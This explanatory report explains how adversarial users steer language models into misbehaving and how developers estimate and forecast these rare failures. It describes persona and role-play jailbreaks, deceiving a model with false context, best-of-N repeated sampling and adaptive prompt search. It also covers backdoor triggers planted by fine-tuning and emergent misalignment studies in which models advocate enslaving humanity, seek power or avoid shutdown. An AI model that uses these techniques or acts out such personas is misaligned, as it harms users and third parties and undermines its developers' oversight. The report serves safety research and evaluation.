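# How adversarial users steer AI models into the contexts where they misbehave

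## Why the rate of misbehaviour depends on who chooses the inputs

How often a large language model misbehaves depends on both the model and its users. Developers train these models to be helpful and to refuse certain requests, and in nearly all conversations the models do roughly what their developers intended. The exceptions tend to occur with a few unusual kinds of input. Most people never produce such inputs, but someone who wants the model to misbehave can search for them.

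The *context* is everything the model is given as input when it acts: the system prompt (standing instructions from whoever built the product), the conversation so far, and any documents or tool results. *Natural traffic* is the mix of contexts that ordinary users and developers produce without trying to make the model misbehave, and the *natural rate* is the share of that traffic in which the model misbehaves. An *attacker* is any user who picks contexts to make the model misbehave, whether a bored teenager or a professional tester, and the *attacker's success rate* is the share of those attempts that succeed.

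A *jailbreak* is an input designed to make a model do what its training or rules forbid. Many work by changing the model's *persona*, the character it is acting as. The polite assistant that most people meet is one persona, and a user can ask for another. A *trigger* is a feature of the input, such as a particular phrase, that switches on a behaviour the model learned in training.

*Misuse* is harm in which a person uses an AI system for a harmful purpose, and *misalignment* is a model's acting on aims or dispositions that its developer did not intend. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's safety strategy, distinguishes them by who the adversary is. In misuse it is the user, who instructs the system to cause harm against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment it is the AI system, which knowingly causes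 harm that the developer did not want. The paper adds that many real scenarios will mix the two. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a primer from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses a looser definition of misalignment that covers any behaviour that diverges from what developers or users intended, even advising someone to walk to the car wash to avoid traffic. Bailey (2024), in *Misuse of AI Through Adversarial Attacks*, informally defines an adversarial attack as an input that causes a model to act in ways its developers did not intend. Under these last two definitions, every successful attack is also a case of misalignment, which is one reason people dispute whether to keep the categories apart.

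Misalignment also varies in extent. It is *context-dependent* when a model takes on harmful aims in a limited set of contexts and neither pursues nor hides them elsewhere. It is *pervasive* when the model has such aims in a wide range of contexts.

### Three ways a user can make a model fail

Suppose a pub uses a chatbot to help run its weekly quiz. The chatbot marks the sheets and has next week's answers, which it has instructions to keep secret until the quiz is over.

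A quiz contestant asks a chatbot for the answers, and it refuses. She then asks for a scene from a play in which a quizmaster reads those answers aloud, and the chatbot writes the scene with the real answers. This is *harmful compliance*, in which the model knowingly does the harmful thing the user asked for. The play is only a wrapper for her original request, and she still gets the answers she wanted.

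Another contestant asks the chatbot to mark the sheets while playing a quizmaster with a grudge against the team at table four, but doesn't mention cheating. The chatbot marks two of table four's correct answers wrong. This is *induced misalignment*, because the input led the model to make a harmful choice that the user did not spell out. The contestant may have hoped for this, or he may only have wanted some jokes in the margin.

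A third contestant falsely writes that the quiz took place last night and that people would now like to see the solutions. The chatbot posts them. It is a *deceived model*, because posting them would have been fine if the contestant's account had been true.

Shah and colleagues describe a category close to the deceived model, called "mistakes", in which the AI system causes harm without realising it. Their example is an agent running a power grid that overloads a transmission line because it is unaware that the line needs maintenance. They leave mistakes out of their strategy because, they argue, ordinary safety engineering copes well when there is no adversary. That argument does not apply in the pub, where the third contestant is an adversary who causes the mistake on purpose and can try another story if the first one fails.

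How we classify these failures depends on what the model could tell about its own act and how much of the harm the user wrote into the request, and neither is always easy to establish. Shah and colleagues concede that they use "knowing" very broadly for AI systems, to include biases instilled by training and even a trained-in belief that some harmful act is good. A fictional framing can also become a false account. If the chatbot had taken the play as a sign that the answers in it were made up, the first contestant's trick would belong with the third's.

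### The natural rate and the attacker's rate

Let m(x) be the chance that the model misbehaves in context x. It is a chance because models usually pick their words with some randomness, so the same context can lead to a refusal on one run and to compliance on the next. If context x makes up a share p(x) of natural traffic, then

natural rate = Σ p(x) · m(x),

where the sum runs over all contexts. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, study the same quantity for models without randomness, where m(x) is always 0 or 1: the probability that an input drawn from a stated distribution leads to an output with some unwanted property.

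An attacker does not draw from natural traffic. Over n independent tries, in contexts x₁ to xₙ, the chance of at least one success is

1 − (1 − m(x₁)) · (1 − m(x₂)) · … · (1 − m(xₙ)),

because the attacker comes away with nothing only if every single try fails. The shares p(x) have dropped out altogether. What matters instead is the set of *reachable contexts*, those that a given user can create with the access they have. The best single try cannot exceed m\*, the largest value of m(x) among them, and n tries cannot exceed 1 − (1 − m\*)ⁿ. That ceiling holds even for an attacker who learns from each refusal and adjusts, so long as every try starts afresh.

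Attackers vary widely in which inputs they can control. A person at a chat window writes only the user's side of the conversation, a developer can also write the system prompt, and a stranger who plants text on a web page can reach any model that reads the page. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), includes attackers' goals, capabilities and knowledge in its taxonomy of attacks on AI systems. In this report's terms, an attacker's capabilities determine which contexts they can put a model in, and their knowledge determines how quickly they find the ones where it misbehaves.

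Formal work on adversarial inputs also moves away from averages. Because nobody usually knows the distribution of malicious inputs beforehand, *An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (2020) assigns no probabilities to the possible input distributions and reasons about the worst case. Such guarantees are hard to obtain. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024) divides a model's inputs into groups and proves a bound on its performance for each, which gives a bound for any mix of inputs users might send. But that model had 64⁴ possible inputs, about 17 million, while a chatbot's contexts can run to many thousands of words, and nobody can cover them all. In practice, testers attack the model and take the best result as a lower estimate of m\*. Shah and colleagues point out that this approach is weak because a bad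 actor may put in much more effort than the testers did. To compensate, they propose giving testers extra advantages, such as full knowledge of the defences.

An attacker can greatly raise the chance of success just by repeating a request. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, calculate that a 1% chance per try becomes a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 tries. They also tested Llama 2 7B Chat, an old open model from Meta, with 160 requests from an earlier jailbreaking study. In that study, 31% of the undisguised requests succeeded on one try. Chouldechova and colleagues sent the same undisguised requests fifty times each, at a setting that makes the choice of words more random, and 83% succeeded at least once. The comparison is imperfect, because the two teams used different judges of success and several of the "harmful" requests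 were tame (one asked for tips on adult dating apps), but the gap is still very wide.

Many published figures for attack success give the share of *goals* that an attacker reached at least once in some number of tries, not the share of attempts that worked. Chouldechova and colleagues argue that two such figures are comparable only if they rest on comparable definitions of success, the same range of goals and the same conditions for the attacker. Even the ranking of attacks can change with the number of tries. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports tests on GPT-4.1-mini, a small OpenAI model, in which random changes to the letters of a request did worse than a specially trained attack model on the first try but better by the fifteenth. In three of the paper's set-ups, all on small models, it took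 223, 320 and 484 tries per request to reach 95% success across the whole set of requests.

An average over many goals also hides differences between them. If an attacker has chance p of reaching a goal on each try, the chance of failing k times in a row is (1 − p)ᵏ, which shrinks exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) tested this on data from 159 harmful requests. It held for individual requests, but for most of the models the average over all requests rose much more slowly, because a few requests rarely succeeded. Suppose one goal has p = 0.1 and another has p = 0.001. After 50 tries the attacker has a 99% chance of having reached the first and a 5% chance of having reached the second. The average is 52%, which greatly understates the risk for the first goal. After 1,000 tries the average is still only 82%. Schaeffer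 and colleagues proved that if the hard goals are distributed in a certain way, the shortfall follows a power law, though *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds no clean power law in jailbreaking data.

### A worked example

Suppose one context in 100,000 is bad, and the model misbehaves half the time in bad contexts and never in others. The natural rate is 0.00001 × 0.5, or five in a million. Ten million ordinary conversations will include about 100 bad contexts and produce about 50 failures.

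If we then add 1,000 conversations from users who know the bad context and go straight to it, those conversations produce about 500 failures. These users account for one conversation in 10,000 but ten of every eleven failures, even though the model and its natural rate are unchanged.

In general, if a share q of all conversations comes from attackers whose success rate is a, and the natural rate is r, the overall rate is

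(1 − q) · r + q · a.

Attackers cause more failures than ordinary users once their share of conversations, q, exceeds roughly r/a, the natural failure rate divided by the attackers' success rate. In the example, that is 0.000005 / 0.5, or one conversation in 100,000. A hundred attackers among ten million users would be enough to double the number of failures.

A natural rate of five in a million does not always conceal a danger of this size. A second model might misbehave with a probability of five in a million in every context. It would also produce about 50 failures in ten million ordinary conversations, but an attacker would gain nothing by choosing the context, and 1,000 hostile conversations would add an average of only 0.005 failures. Counting failures in natural traffic cannot distinguish the two models. That requires examining which contexts the failures occur in, or searching for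 failures as an attacker would. The staged experiments in which models lie or blackmail are searches of this kind, and CSIS rightly calls them stress tests rather than ordinary interactions. They provide evidence about m\* but very little about the natural rate.

Failures in ordinary conversations are much harder to count than those in hostile ones, because the judge that flags failures makes mistakes. Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate is the true rate times the share of real failures the judge catches, plus the share of conversations without a failure times the fraction of those it wrongly flags. Suppose the judge wrongly flags one in 1,000 conversations that contain no failure. In ten million ordinary conversations, it would raise about 10,000 false alarms, far more than the 50 real failures. In 1,000 hostile conversations, half of which are real failures,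 it would raise an average of 0.5 false alarms.

### The cost of search

The users who added 500 failures already knew which contexts to try. A user who guesses contexts at random from natural traffic has a five-in-a-million chance of success per try and needs about 200,000 tries on average. A thousand guesses give this user about a 0.5% chance of success. The informed user needs two tries on average. The outcome in this example therefore depends on how hard it is to learn which contexts to try, and the natural rate alone does not determine that.

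Wu and Hilton describe a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled 256-bit number of the kind used in cryptography. If we treat the hash as random, we can estimate that a given output will appear for about one in 2²⁵⁶ inputs, but finding even one of those inputs is computationally infeasible. An attacker can do no better against such a model than guess at random, so a low rate of misbehaviour does protect against deliberate attacks.

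At the other extreme stands a theoretical result by Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*. They treat a model as a mixture of a well-behaved and an ill-behaved component, where the ill-behaved one has a small weight α before any prompt arrives. Each sentence written in the ill-behaved style is evidence that the text comes from that component, and raises its weight relative to the other by a factor of about e^β on average, where β measures how distinct the two styles are. Small weights grow quickly under repeated multiplication. Wolf and colleagues prove that a prompt of

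(1/β) · (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

sentences is enough to bring the whole model within ε of the ill-behaved component's level of behaviour. The rarity of the bad behaviour enters only through its logarithm. They estimated β at between 5 and 20 for models in the Llama family. At those values, making the ill-behaved component a thousand times rarer obliges the attacker to write between a third of a sentence and one and a half sentences more.

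The theorem fits the way persona jailbreaks work, and in an experiment with Llama 2 13B Chat, about three sentences made the model disagreeable. But it depends on its assumptions. Nobody can extract the two components from a real model, so Wolf and colleagues trained a copy of the model to behave badly as a stand-in and took their attacking sentences from it. An ordinary chat user has no such copy. The result also does not hold if training removes the behaviour entirely, so that α is zero. In a conversation, the model's own well-behaved replies shift the weights back, so the attacker has to write more. Wolf and colleagues also estimated that β was about five times higher in the safety-trained model than in the same model before that training. They conjecture that this kind of training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to trigger.

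Real models lie somewhere between the hash and the mixture. The contexts where they misbehave have meaning that a person can reason about, which puts the models closer to the mixture than a developer would like. How close they are depends on the behaviour and has to be measured.

### What the rate leaves out

A rate counts all failures equally, however much harm they do. Weighting each context by h(x), the harm a failure there would do, gives Σ p(x) · m(x) · h(x), which is closer to what people care about, though the harms are seldom known. Wu and Hilton mention outcomes so catastrophic that even one occurrence in a deployed model's lifetime is unacceptable. For such outcomes, a natural rate of five in a million is still too high.

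Attackers look for inputs that cause a particular harmful failure, whereas failures in ordinary use are untargeted and many are trivial. *Frontier Language Models are not Robust to Adversarial Arithmetic* (2023) offers evidence on this point from a harmless task, using models that are now old. One language model wrote arguments to persuade others to accept wrong sums, and steering a model to a chosen wrong answer proved almost as easy as causing any error.

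The rate also doesn't reflect who is harmed. A failure in natural traffic often harms the person in the conversation, who gets bad advice or broken software. When an attacker succeeds, he gets what he wanted, and any victim is usually someone else, who never used the model and cannot report the fault. Some of the 500 extra failures in the example might have harmed no one, because they came from hobbyists who only wanted to see whether it could be done.

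Finally, the formula for n independent tries leaves out copying, because it describes a lone attacker. If one user finds the bad context after 200,000 guesses and posts it where 1,000 others read it, the search averages 200 guesses per reader, and each reader now succeeds half the time. *Anyone Can Jailbreak* (2025) reports that online communities regularly circulate working jailbreaks, and that these need no special access or technical skill. When users share what they find, their success depends on the skill of the best searcher among them. Publication also lets the developer train the model against the context, but Wu and Hilton note that this protection generally transfers poorly to inputs found by a different search method.

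## Forecasting rare failures from small tests

Before releasing a model, a developer might test it on thousands or even millions of queries, but users may then send billions. Anthropic's *Forecasting rare behaviors*, a research summary for general readers, gives the example of a jailbreak that fails in thousands of test attempts and then works after about a million in real use. The chance of at least one success rises with the number of attempts, and developers would like to predict how fast it will rise, ideally from a test in which no attempt succeeded.

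Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, proposed a way to find out. They define the *elicitation probability* of a query as the chance that a single reply to it shows a given behaviour, such as explaining how to make a poison. This is m(x) from the previous section, for one behaviour at a time. A tester who takes one reply per query gets a list of passes and failures, which may contain no failures. Elicitation probabilities also show how likely each query that passed was to fail.

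### Extending the line

Jones and colleagues forecast three quantities for a deployment of n queries: the highest elicitation probability among them (the "worst-query risk"), the share of queries whose elicitation probability exceeds some threshold, and the chance that at least one of n replies shows the behaviour. All three can depend heavily on the few most dangerous queries, so the forecaster needs to know how elicitation probabilities are distributed above the range seen in the test.

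Extreme value theory, which engineers use to estimate hundred-year floods from a few decades of records, offers some help in forecasting rare failures. Under fairly general conditions, the highest of many independent draws follows one of only three patterns, whatever the rest of the distribution looks like. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which queries become rarer by the same factor with each fixed increase in score. They argue for this partly by analogy with training language models, where the error tends to fall as a power of the amount of optimisation. Drawing more queries and keeping the most dangerous is also a crude kind of optimisation.

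The method has three steps:

1. Convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises with p but has no upper limit.
2. Take the ten highest scores in the test and fit a straight line, ln S(ψ) = aψ + b, where S(ψ) is the share of queries that score above ψ.
3. Extend the line to the score that only one query in n exceeds, and convert that score back into a probability.

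If we write p as 10⁻ᵏ, the line means that every tenfold increase in the number of queries divides k by the same factor. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 queries, and the most dangerous has an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 (k = 4), while the tenth most dangerous has one in a million (k = 6). Roughly one query in 1,000 reaches the first level and one in 100 reaches the second, so going from 100 queries to 1,000 divided k by 1.5. To forecast for larger numbers of queries, we divide k by 1.5 again for each further tenfold increase.

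| Number of queries | k | Probability that one query in this many exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (from the test) | 6 | 0.0001% |
| 1,000 (from the test) | 4 | 0.01% |
| 10,000 (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 (forecast) | 1.19 | 6.5% |

If this test had sampled one reply per query, it would have had less than a 0.2% chance of showing any failure. Yet the worst of a million queries is forecast to produce a failure about one time in fifteen.

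Because the example uses only two points, changing one can greatly change the forecast. If the most dangerous test query's probability had been one in 1,000, the forecast for 100,000 queries would have risen from 1.7% to 18%. Fitting ten points reduces this effect, but Jones and colleagues acknowledge that their forecasts remain sensitive to which queries are in the test.

### How accurate the forecasts were

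To study misuse, Jones and colleagues chose 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and biological agents. A version of Claude trained only to be helpful wrote 100,000 queries designed to get an answer to each. Sampling enough replies to measure small probabilities takes a lot of compute, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, or of a key word within it. They tested two Claude models and their base models.

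A second set of experiments tested for misaligned choices. The queries were 100,000 system prompts that set up Claude 3.5 Sonnet as an assistant in business, medicine and other fields. The model then answered two-option questions in which one option meant seeking power, avoiding shutdown or moving its own weights elsewhere. Nobody wrote these system prompts to elicit such choices, so this experiment is closer to natural traffic.

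The test sets held 100 to 1,000 queries, and most of the forecasts were for 10,000 to 90,000 queries. For comparison, Jones and colleagues also used a simpler approach, the log-normal method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores in the test. The table gives average errors in orders of magnitude, so an error of 1 means the forecast was off by a factor of ten.

| Forecast | Ten highest scores | Log-normal |
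|---|---|---|
| Misuse: worst query | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Misuse: share of queries above a threshold | 0.8 | 3.7 |
| Misuse: chance of at least one harmful reply | 1.3 | 2.5 |
| Misaligned choices: worst system prompt | 0.06 | 0.12 |
| Misaligned choices: share of system prompts above 50% | 1.05 | 4.1 |

The average error of 1.7 is a factor of 50, but some large misses pull it up. The forecast for the worst query was within a factor of ten 72% of the time. It was too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for the log-normal method. Low forecasts are more dangerous than high ones because they falsely reassure the developer. The log-normal method did worst at forecasting the share of queries above a threshold, with errors of several thousandfold, because most queries are harmless and a curve fitted to them predicts the exceptions poorly. It was about as good as the other method when the researchers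 averaged the model's choices over ten questions.

The fixed sentence is a poor measure of real harm, since a model can give the same instructions in many other words. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 replies to each of 10,000 queries and checked them for the key word. Forecasts for the worst query were off by an average of 0.17 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 1.5. Assuming that deployment would be no worse than the worst test query gave an error of a factor of 3.

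### Estimating the rate by searching

Wu and Hilton had tackled a related problem a few months earlier. They tested ways to estimate how often a random input makes a model produce one particular word or word fragment, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Their models were tiny, with one to four layers, and each method could use only 65,536 runs of the model. To check the estimates, they ran each model about 4 billion times on each of eight kinds of random text.

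Their most accurate methods used *importance sampling*. The tester draws inputs from a different distribution, in which failures are common, and then weights each input to correct for the change. An input that is 1,000 times as likely under the tester's distribution as under the original gets a weight of 1/1,000. The tester can therefore search for failures as an attacker would and still estimate how often they occur for people who aren't looking for them. Wu and Hilton point out that any attack method can be used, provided that the tester can calculate the weights.

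For the rarest targets, however, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) reports that the search often finds no input that works, so the estimate falls to zero. Wu and Hilton also tried methods that need no example of a failure. The better one split the model's final internal state into two parts, assumed that the parts vary independently, and recombined them across runs, so that n runs gave n² artificial states. It performed better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling. A later talk on this research, *Low probability estimation*, describes a move to theoretical work on simpler models, guided by the conjecture that an algorithm that exploits the model's structure can estimate anything random sampling can, at least as well.

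Two later papers apply these ideas to whole replies. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) adjusted a model's internal activity to make harmful replies more common, sampled from the altered model, and reweighted the results. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain repetition, which makes it more practical to judge the full reply rather than rely on the fixed sentence. In *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended a small model with a copy that no longer tended to refuse, measured how often the blends complied with harmful requests, and extrapolated to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer samples than plain sampling to distinguish requests the model never answers from those it answers very rarely. Both methods require access to the model's inner workings,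 which developers have but ordinary users don't.

### When the test leaves something out

These two methods estimate the risk of a given query. To forecast the risk of queries that nobody has sent yet, Jones and colleagues assume that test and deployment queries come from the same distribution. Pernice and Aranguri suggest that the resulting straight line may reflect the collection of prompts more than the model. If so, a developer cannot apply the forecast to a different collection.

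Small changes in wording can make a model much more likely to comply with a harmful request. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Microsoft's Phi-4 model had about a one-in-a-million chance of complying with the original and a 19% chance with the worst rewording. The researchers used 30% of all the rewordings to forecast the worst case among the rest, and the forecasts were accurate. This was an easy test, though, because the random split put rewordings of the same requests in both groups.

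In *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, Schwarzer and Niekum (2026) found that the forecast can fail even when the two distributions are identical. They used real prompts marked as toxic in a public collection of chats, and measured the probability that a model's reply would begin with an offensive word. With 44 test prompts, the forecast for the worst prompt was too low for all eleven models they tried. At the deployment size where each model's forecast was least accurate, it was typically too low by a factor of 5 to 246, depending on the model. Larger models were no more predictable than smaller ones.

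One cause of forecasting errors is that a test can miss a rare kind of prompt by chance. If one prompt in 1,000 belongs to a dangerous kind, a test of 44 will probably contain none and a deployment of 10,000 will contain about ten. The ten highest test scores then all come from ordinary prompts, so the line is fitted only to those. Fitting the line differently can't help if scores on ordinary prompts can't be used to predict scores on the rare ones. Larger tests are more likely to include the rare kind, but their forecasts can still be wrong. On a similar measure, Schwarzer and Niekum's forecasts were too low on average with 1,000 test prompts and too high with 5,000 or 25,000.

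The proposed remedy is to train the model until the line predicts its worst failures accurately. In a game where a small model had to keep a password secret, this reduced the forecast's squared error about sixtyfold. The training needs a safeguard, because a model can also become predictable by becoming worse. In a trial without one, the forecasts improved, but the highest chance of a leak rose from about 11% to over 50%.

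### Users who learn from each reply

Jones and colleagues studied attackers who do not adapt, but note that real attackers may. When a user adjusts each prompt based on the last reply, the attempts are no longer independent draws from a fixed distribution.

Suppose a prompt works only if it gets twenty features right, such as its tone and the role it gives the model. If each test prompt has an even chance of getting each feature right, about one in a million will work (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). But a user who changes one feature at a time, and can tell from the reply whether the change helped, needs at most 21 tries to find a prompt that works.

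Her advantage comes entirely from the replies. If a model refused in identical words until all twenty features were right, she could only guess, as with the hash in the previous section. But real refusals can give her information, since a model may answer part of a request or explain what it objects to.

Schwarzer and Niekum's password game gives some idea of what such a search can do. Some of their prompts ended in text that an algorithm had optimised step by step against the model. The algorithm could see the model's internal calculations, so it had more information than a chat user would. The mildest family of prompts never had more than a 0.7% chance of extracting the password, whereas the optimised prompts had a better than even chance for 25 of the 40 passwords. The researchers then used only the mildest family to forecast the worst case in a mixture of 891 prompts from the other families,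 four of them optimised. The forecast was too low in 67 of 70 cases, typically by several orders of magnitude.

A forecast can still hold when attackers adapt if we count whole attacks instead of single prompts. Suppose a tester builds an automated attacker that gets thirty messages to break the model, learning as it goes, and then starts again with no memory. Each run is an independent draw from that attacker's distribution, and the chance that a run succeeds can replace the elicitation probability. Pernice and Aranguri note that their method would work the same way for any pass-or-fail check, including an attack over many turns, though they did not try this.

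Jones and colleagues tested forecasts on two attackers, a cheap and an expensive Claude model, which wrote their own attack prompts and did not adapt them as they went. The researchers used small samples of prompts from each model to predict which would find the more dangerous prompt on the same budget. The forecasts were right 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always picking the model that won more often. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, accuracy rose to 79%. So a developer can roughly forecast how far a known attacker will get. The forecast stops being reliable when the attacker finds a new method or begins to use lessons from one run in the next.

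A developer could also build in a margin by forecasting for more queries. Schwarzer and Niekum show that if deployment queries exceed each high level of risk at most ρ times as often as test queries do, forecasting for ρn queries instead of n allows for the difference. For the user with twenty features to get right, at least one in 21 tries works, compared with one in a million test prompts, so ρ is about 50,000 and her 21 tries count as roughly a million test queries. To use this correction, though, the developer has to know in advance how well people will search. Schwarzer and Niekum also prove that even if test and deployment queries are almost identical by standard measures, their worst cases can differ by any amount, because a handful of dangerous prompts among millions barely affects those measures.

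Jones and colleagues suggest continuing to forecast after release, using the highest elicitation probabilities in live traffic to track how close the model is to failing. This would include new kinds of query as they arrive. It works best against a slow search by many people, because a user who needs only 21 tries may finish before anyone updates the forecast.

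## Models trained into a bad persona that a prompt can call up

Training can leave a model that behaves very badly on one kind of prompt while its answers to everything else look normal. The best-known examples followed from a chance discovery by Jan Betley and colleagues, described in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then OpenAI's main chat model, which means they trained the finished model a little further on a small set of examples. The examples were 6,000 coding requests, each answered with code that had security holes, with no warning about them.

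The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code, but it also gave malicious answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. It might answer a question about humans and AI by saying that AI should enslave humanity, or give a bored user a suggestion that could kill them. The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler* reports that the model gave such answers to neutral, open-ended questions about 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Betley and colleagues named the effect *emergent misalignment*.

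The researchers trained other models for comparison. One was trained on the same requests answered with secure code, and it stayed well behaved. Another was trained on the same insecure answers, but with the user asking for insecure code for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. It also seemed well behaved, which suggested that the intention implied by the examples mattered more than the code. A third was fine-tuned to comply with harmful requests. The insecure-code model refused such requests much more often than this third model, yet was more misaligned on several other tests. So training on insecure code had done something other than remove refusals, and a user who wanted help with a crime would have found the insecure-code model less useful than the third.

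Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4.1 on the same examples as the teaching model and again found almost no misalignment on plain questions. But when they presented the questions as material for a class, as in the training data, 7.1% of the answers were misaligned. The secure-code model stayed near zero either way. GPT-4o showed almost no effect, with 0.3% of answers misaligned.

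### Adding a trigger

Betley and colleagues also trained models to write insecure code only when a particular trigger appeared in the user's message. They then asked the unrelated questions with and without the trigger. Only about one answer in 1,000 was misaligned without the trigger, but with it the models gave misaligned answers more often than the original insecure-code model, whose rate was 20%.

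If a tester asks this model eight ordinary questions 100 times each, about one of the 800 answers should be misaligned, and the tester could easily dismiss it as a mistake by the judge. With the trigger in every prompt, more than 160 would be misaligned. Asking more questions doesn't help if none of them contains the trigger, and Jones and colleagues' forecasts would miss the problem for the same reason.

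*Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (Saxena, 2026) tests whether a model can learn to misbehave only when a trigger is present if its training data contain no good behaviour for contrast. Saxena fine-tuned three small open models only on harmful advice, and every request included an instruction to put the answer between certain tags. The table gives the range of misalignment rates across the three models on unrelated questions.

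| Subject of the harmful advice | Without the trigger | With the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 0.0–1.0% | 12.2–22.8% |
| Extreme sports | 1.3–2.5% | 8.8–26.3% |
| Finance | 6.3–16.3% | 21.3–40.0% |

Models trained on the same medical advice without a trigger had misalignment rates of 9.5% to 23.5%. The formatting instruction therefore confined almost all of the medical models' bad behaviour to prompts that included it, although their fine-tuning data contained no good answers. The finance models misbehaved more often without the trigger. Saxena suggests this is because ideas such as risk and return are part of so much general knowledge that a model cannot easily separate them from it.

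An attacker doesn't need the exact trigger, because similar phrases can also work. One of Saxena's models gave misaligned answers 21.8% of the time with the original instruction, and 11.2% and 10.0% of the time with two rewordings. In another model, the trigger was a stock phrase about a duck, and other phrases about ducks worked about as well, one of them better. Saxena concludes that the models respond to the trigger's meaning rather than its surface form. But both rewordings kept the original's tags, and all the duck phrases mentioned ducks, so shared words may explain part of the result. A trigger with working variants is much easier to find by searching than a planted trigger that is an arbitrary string nobody would guess.

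Even the original insecure-code model, which had no planted trigger, gave misaligned answers more often when the prompts resembled coding tasks. Dubiński and colleagues note that the rate rose from 20% to 65%.

### Features for bad characters

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025), a study from OpenAI, offers an explanation for why training on insecure code should make a model praise dictators. Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-4o on wrong answers in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and each set of answers made the model broadly misaligned. Reinforcement learning had the same effect on o3-mini, a reasoning model, which received only a score that was higher for bad answers. Because a score carries much less information than thousands of written examples, Wang and colleagues take this as a hint that the training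 drew on something the model already contained.

To look for it, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a second network that learns to describe a model's internal activity as a combination of a few "features" from a very large set. Here the set had 2.1 million features. The search had four steps:

1. Run the model on the same test questions before and after fine-tuning on bad answers, and record how active each feature is.
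2. Keep the 1,000 features whose activity rose most.
3. Strengthen or weaken each of these directly inside the model, and keep the ten that most affect misalignment.
4. Read the texts that activate those ten most strongly, to work out what each one represents.

Step 3 matters because a feature could become more active after training without affecting the answers. To strengthen a feature, the researchers added a multiple of its direction to the model's internal activity at one layer while the model wrote its reply. They limited the size of the multiple so that no more than 10% of replies became incoherent.

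The feature with the largest effect responds to toxic speech, particularly quotations from morally dubious characters. Wang and colleagues call it the "toxic persona" feature. It also responds strongly to jailbreaks, especially those that ask the model to adopt a persona. When they strengthened it in the original GPT-4o, which had no bad fine-tuning, the model gave misaligned answers in the style of a comic-book villain. When they weakened it in the fine-tuned models, misalignment fell. The feature's activity alone separated every misaligned model in the main comparison from every aligned one.

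Several of the other nine features respond to sarcasm, satire and descriptions of what not to do, and they have different effects. Strengthening the toxic persona made the model recommend more illegal acts without making it less accurate, while strengthening a satire feature caused factual errors. The bad persona may therefore be a blend of several characters, in proportions that depend on the training data.

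Wang and colleagues propose that a model learns many characters from the text in its first round of training, including some bad ones. Fine-tuning on bad answers then strengthens the characters who would give such answers, because that is an easy way to fit the examples. Those characters also have opinions about humanity. Some direct support came from the reasoning models, which sometimes mentioned other personas in their written reasoning after training on bad answers. These included a "bad boy" and DAN, a well-known persona jailbreak.

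This account resembles Wolf and colleagues' theory that a model is a mixture of good and bad components. Fine-tuning raises the weight of the bad component before the user enters a prompt, while a trigger raises it only in certain contexts. A persona jailbreak can activate the same feature without changing the model.

### Prompts that fit the persona

If a jailbreak and bad training act on the same internal features, each should make the other more effective. Su, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this on two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-14B, in *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models*. By "character" they mean a lasting disposition that a model acquires in training and may or may not show in a given conversation. They had GPT-5 answer ordinary questions about health, careers and cars as an evil, a sycophantic or a hallucinating assistant, then fine-tuned the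 models on its answers.

They then put 100 harmful requests to each model, framed to suit its character. A reply counted as a success only if it contained usable harmful material, not just a villainous tone. In a second experiment, they trained models on 500 examples that paired a trigger with a bad answer and 500 that had a good answer and no trigger. They tested these models with the trigger and the matching framing together.

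| Model and character | Framing alone, original model | Framing alone, model trained on the character | Framing and trigger, model trained with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, evil | 1% | 76% | 89% |
| Llama, sycophantic | 0% | 56% | 58% |
| Llama, hallucinating | 0% | 72% | 82% |
| Qwen, evil | 0% | 81% | 95% |
| Qwen, sycophantic | 0% | 45% | 44% |
| Qwen, hallucinating | 0% | 81% | 88% |

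The framing almost never worked on the original models, so the weakness came from the fine-tuning. Someone who knows the trigger can get a high success rate from the models in the last column. Without the trigger, those models refused 92% to 97% of the time, so a tester who didn't know it would probably have thought them safe. The last two columns can't be used to compare prompts and triggers directly, because the trigger models also received the matching framing and were trained on different data.

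These successes are mostly harmful compliance, since the attacker supplied a harmful request and the persona led the model to answer it. The misaligned answers in Betley's experiment are closer to induced misalignment, because the questions were neutral and the harmful content came from the model. Su and colleagues treat a model's bad persona as something an attacker can exploit.

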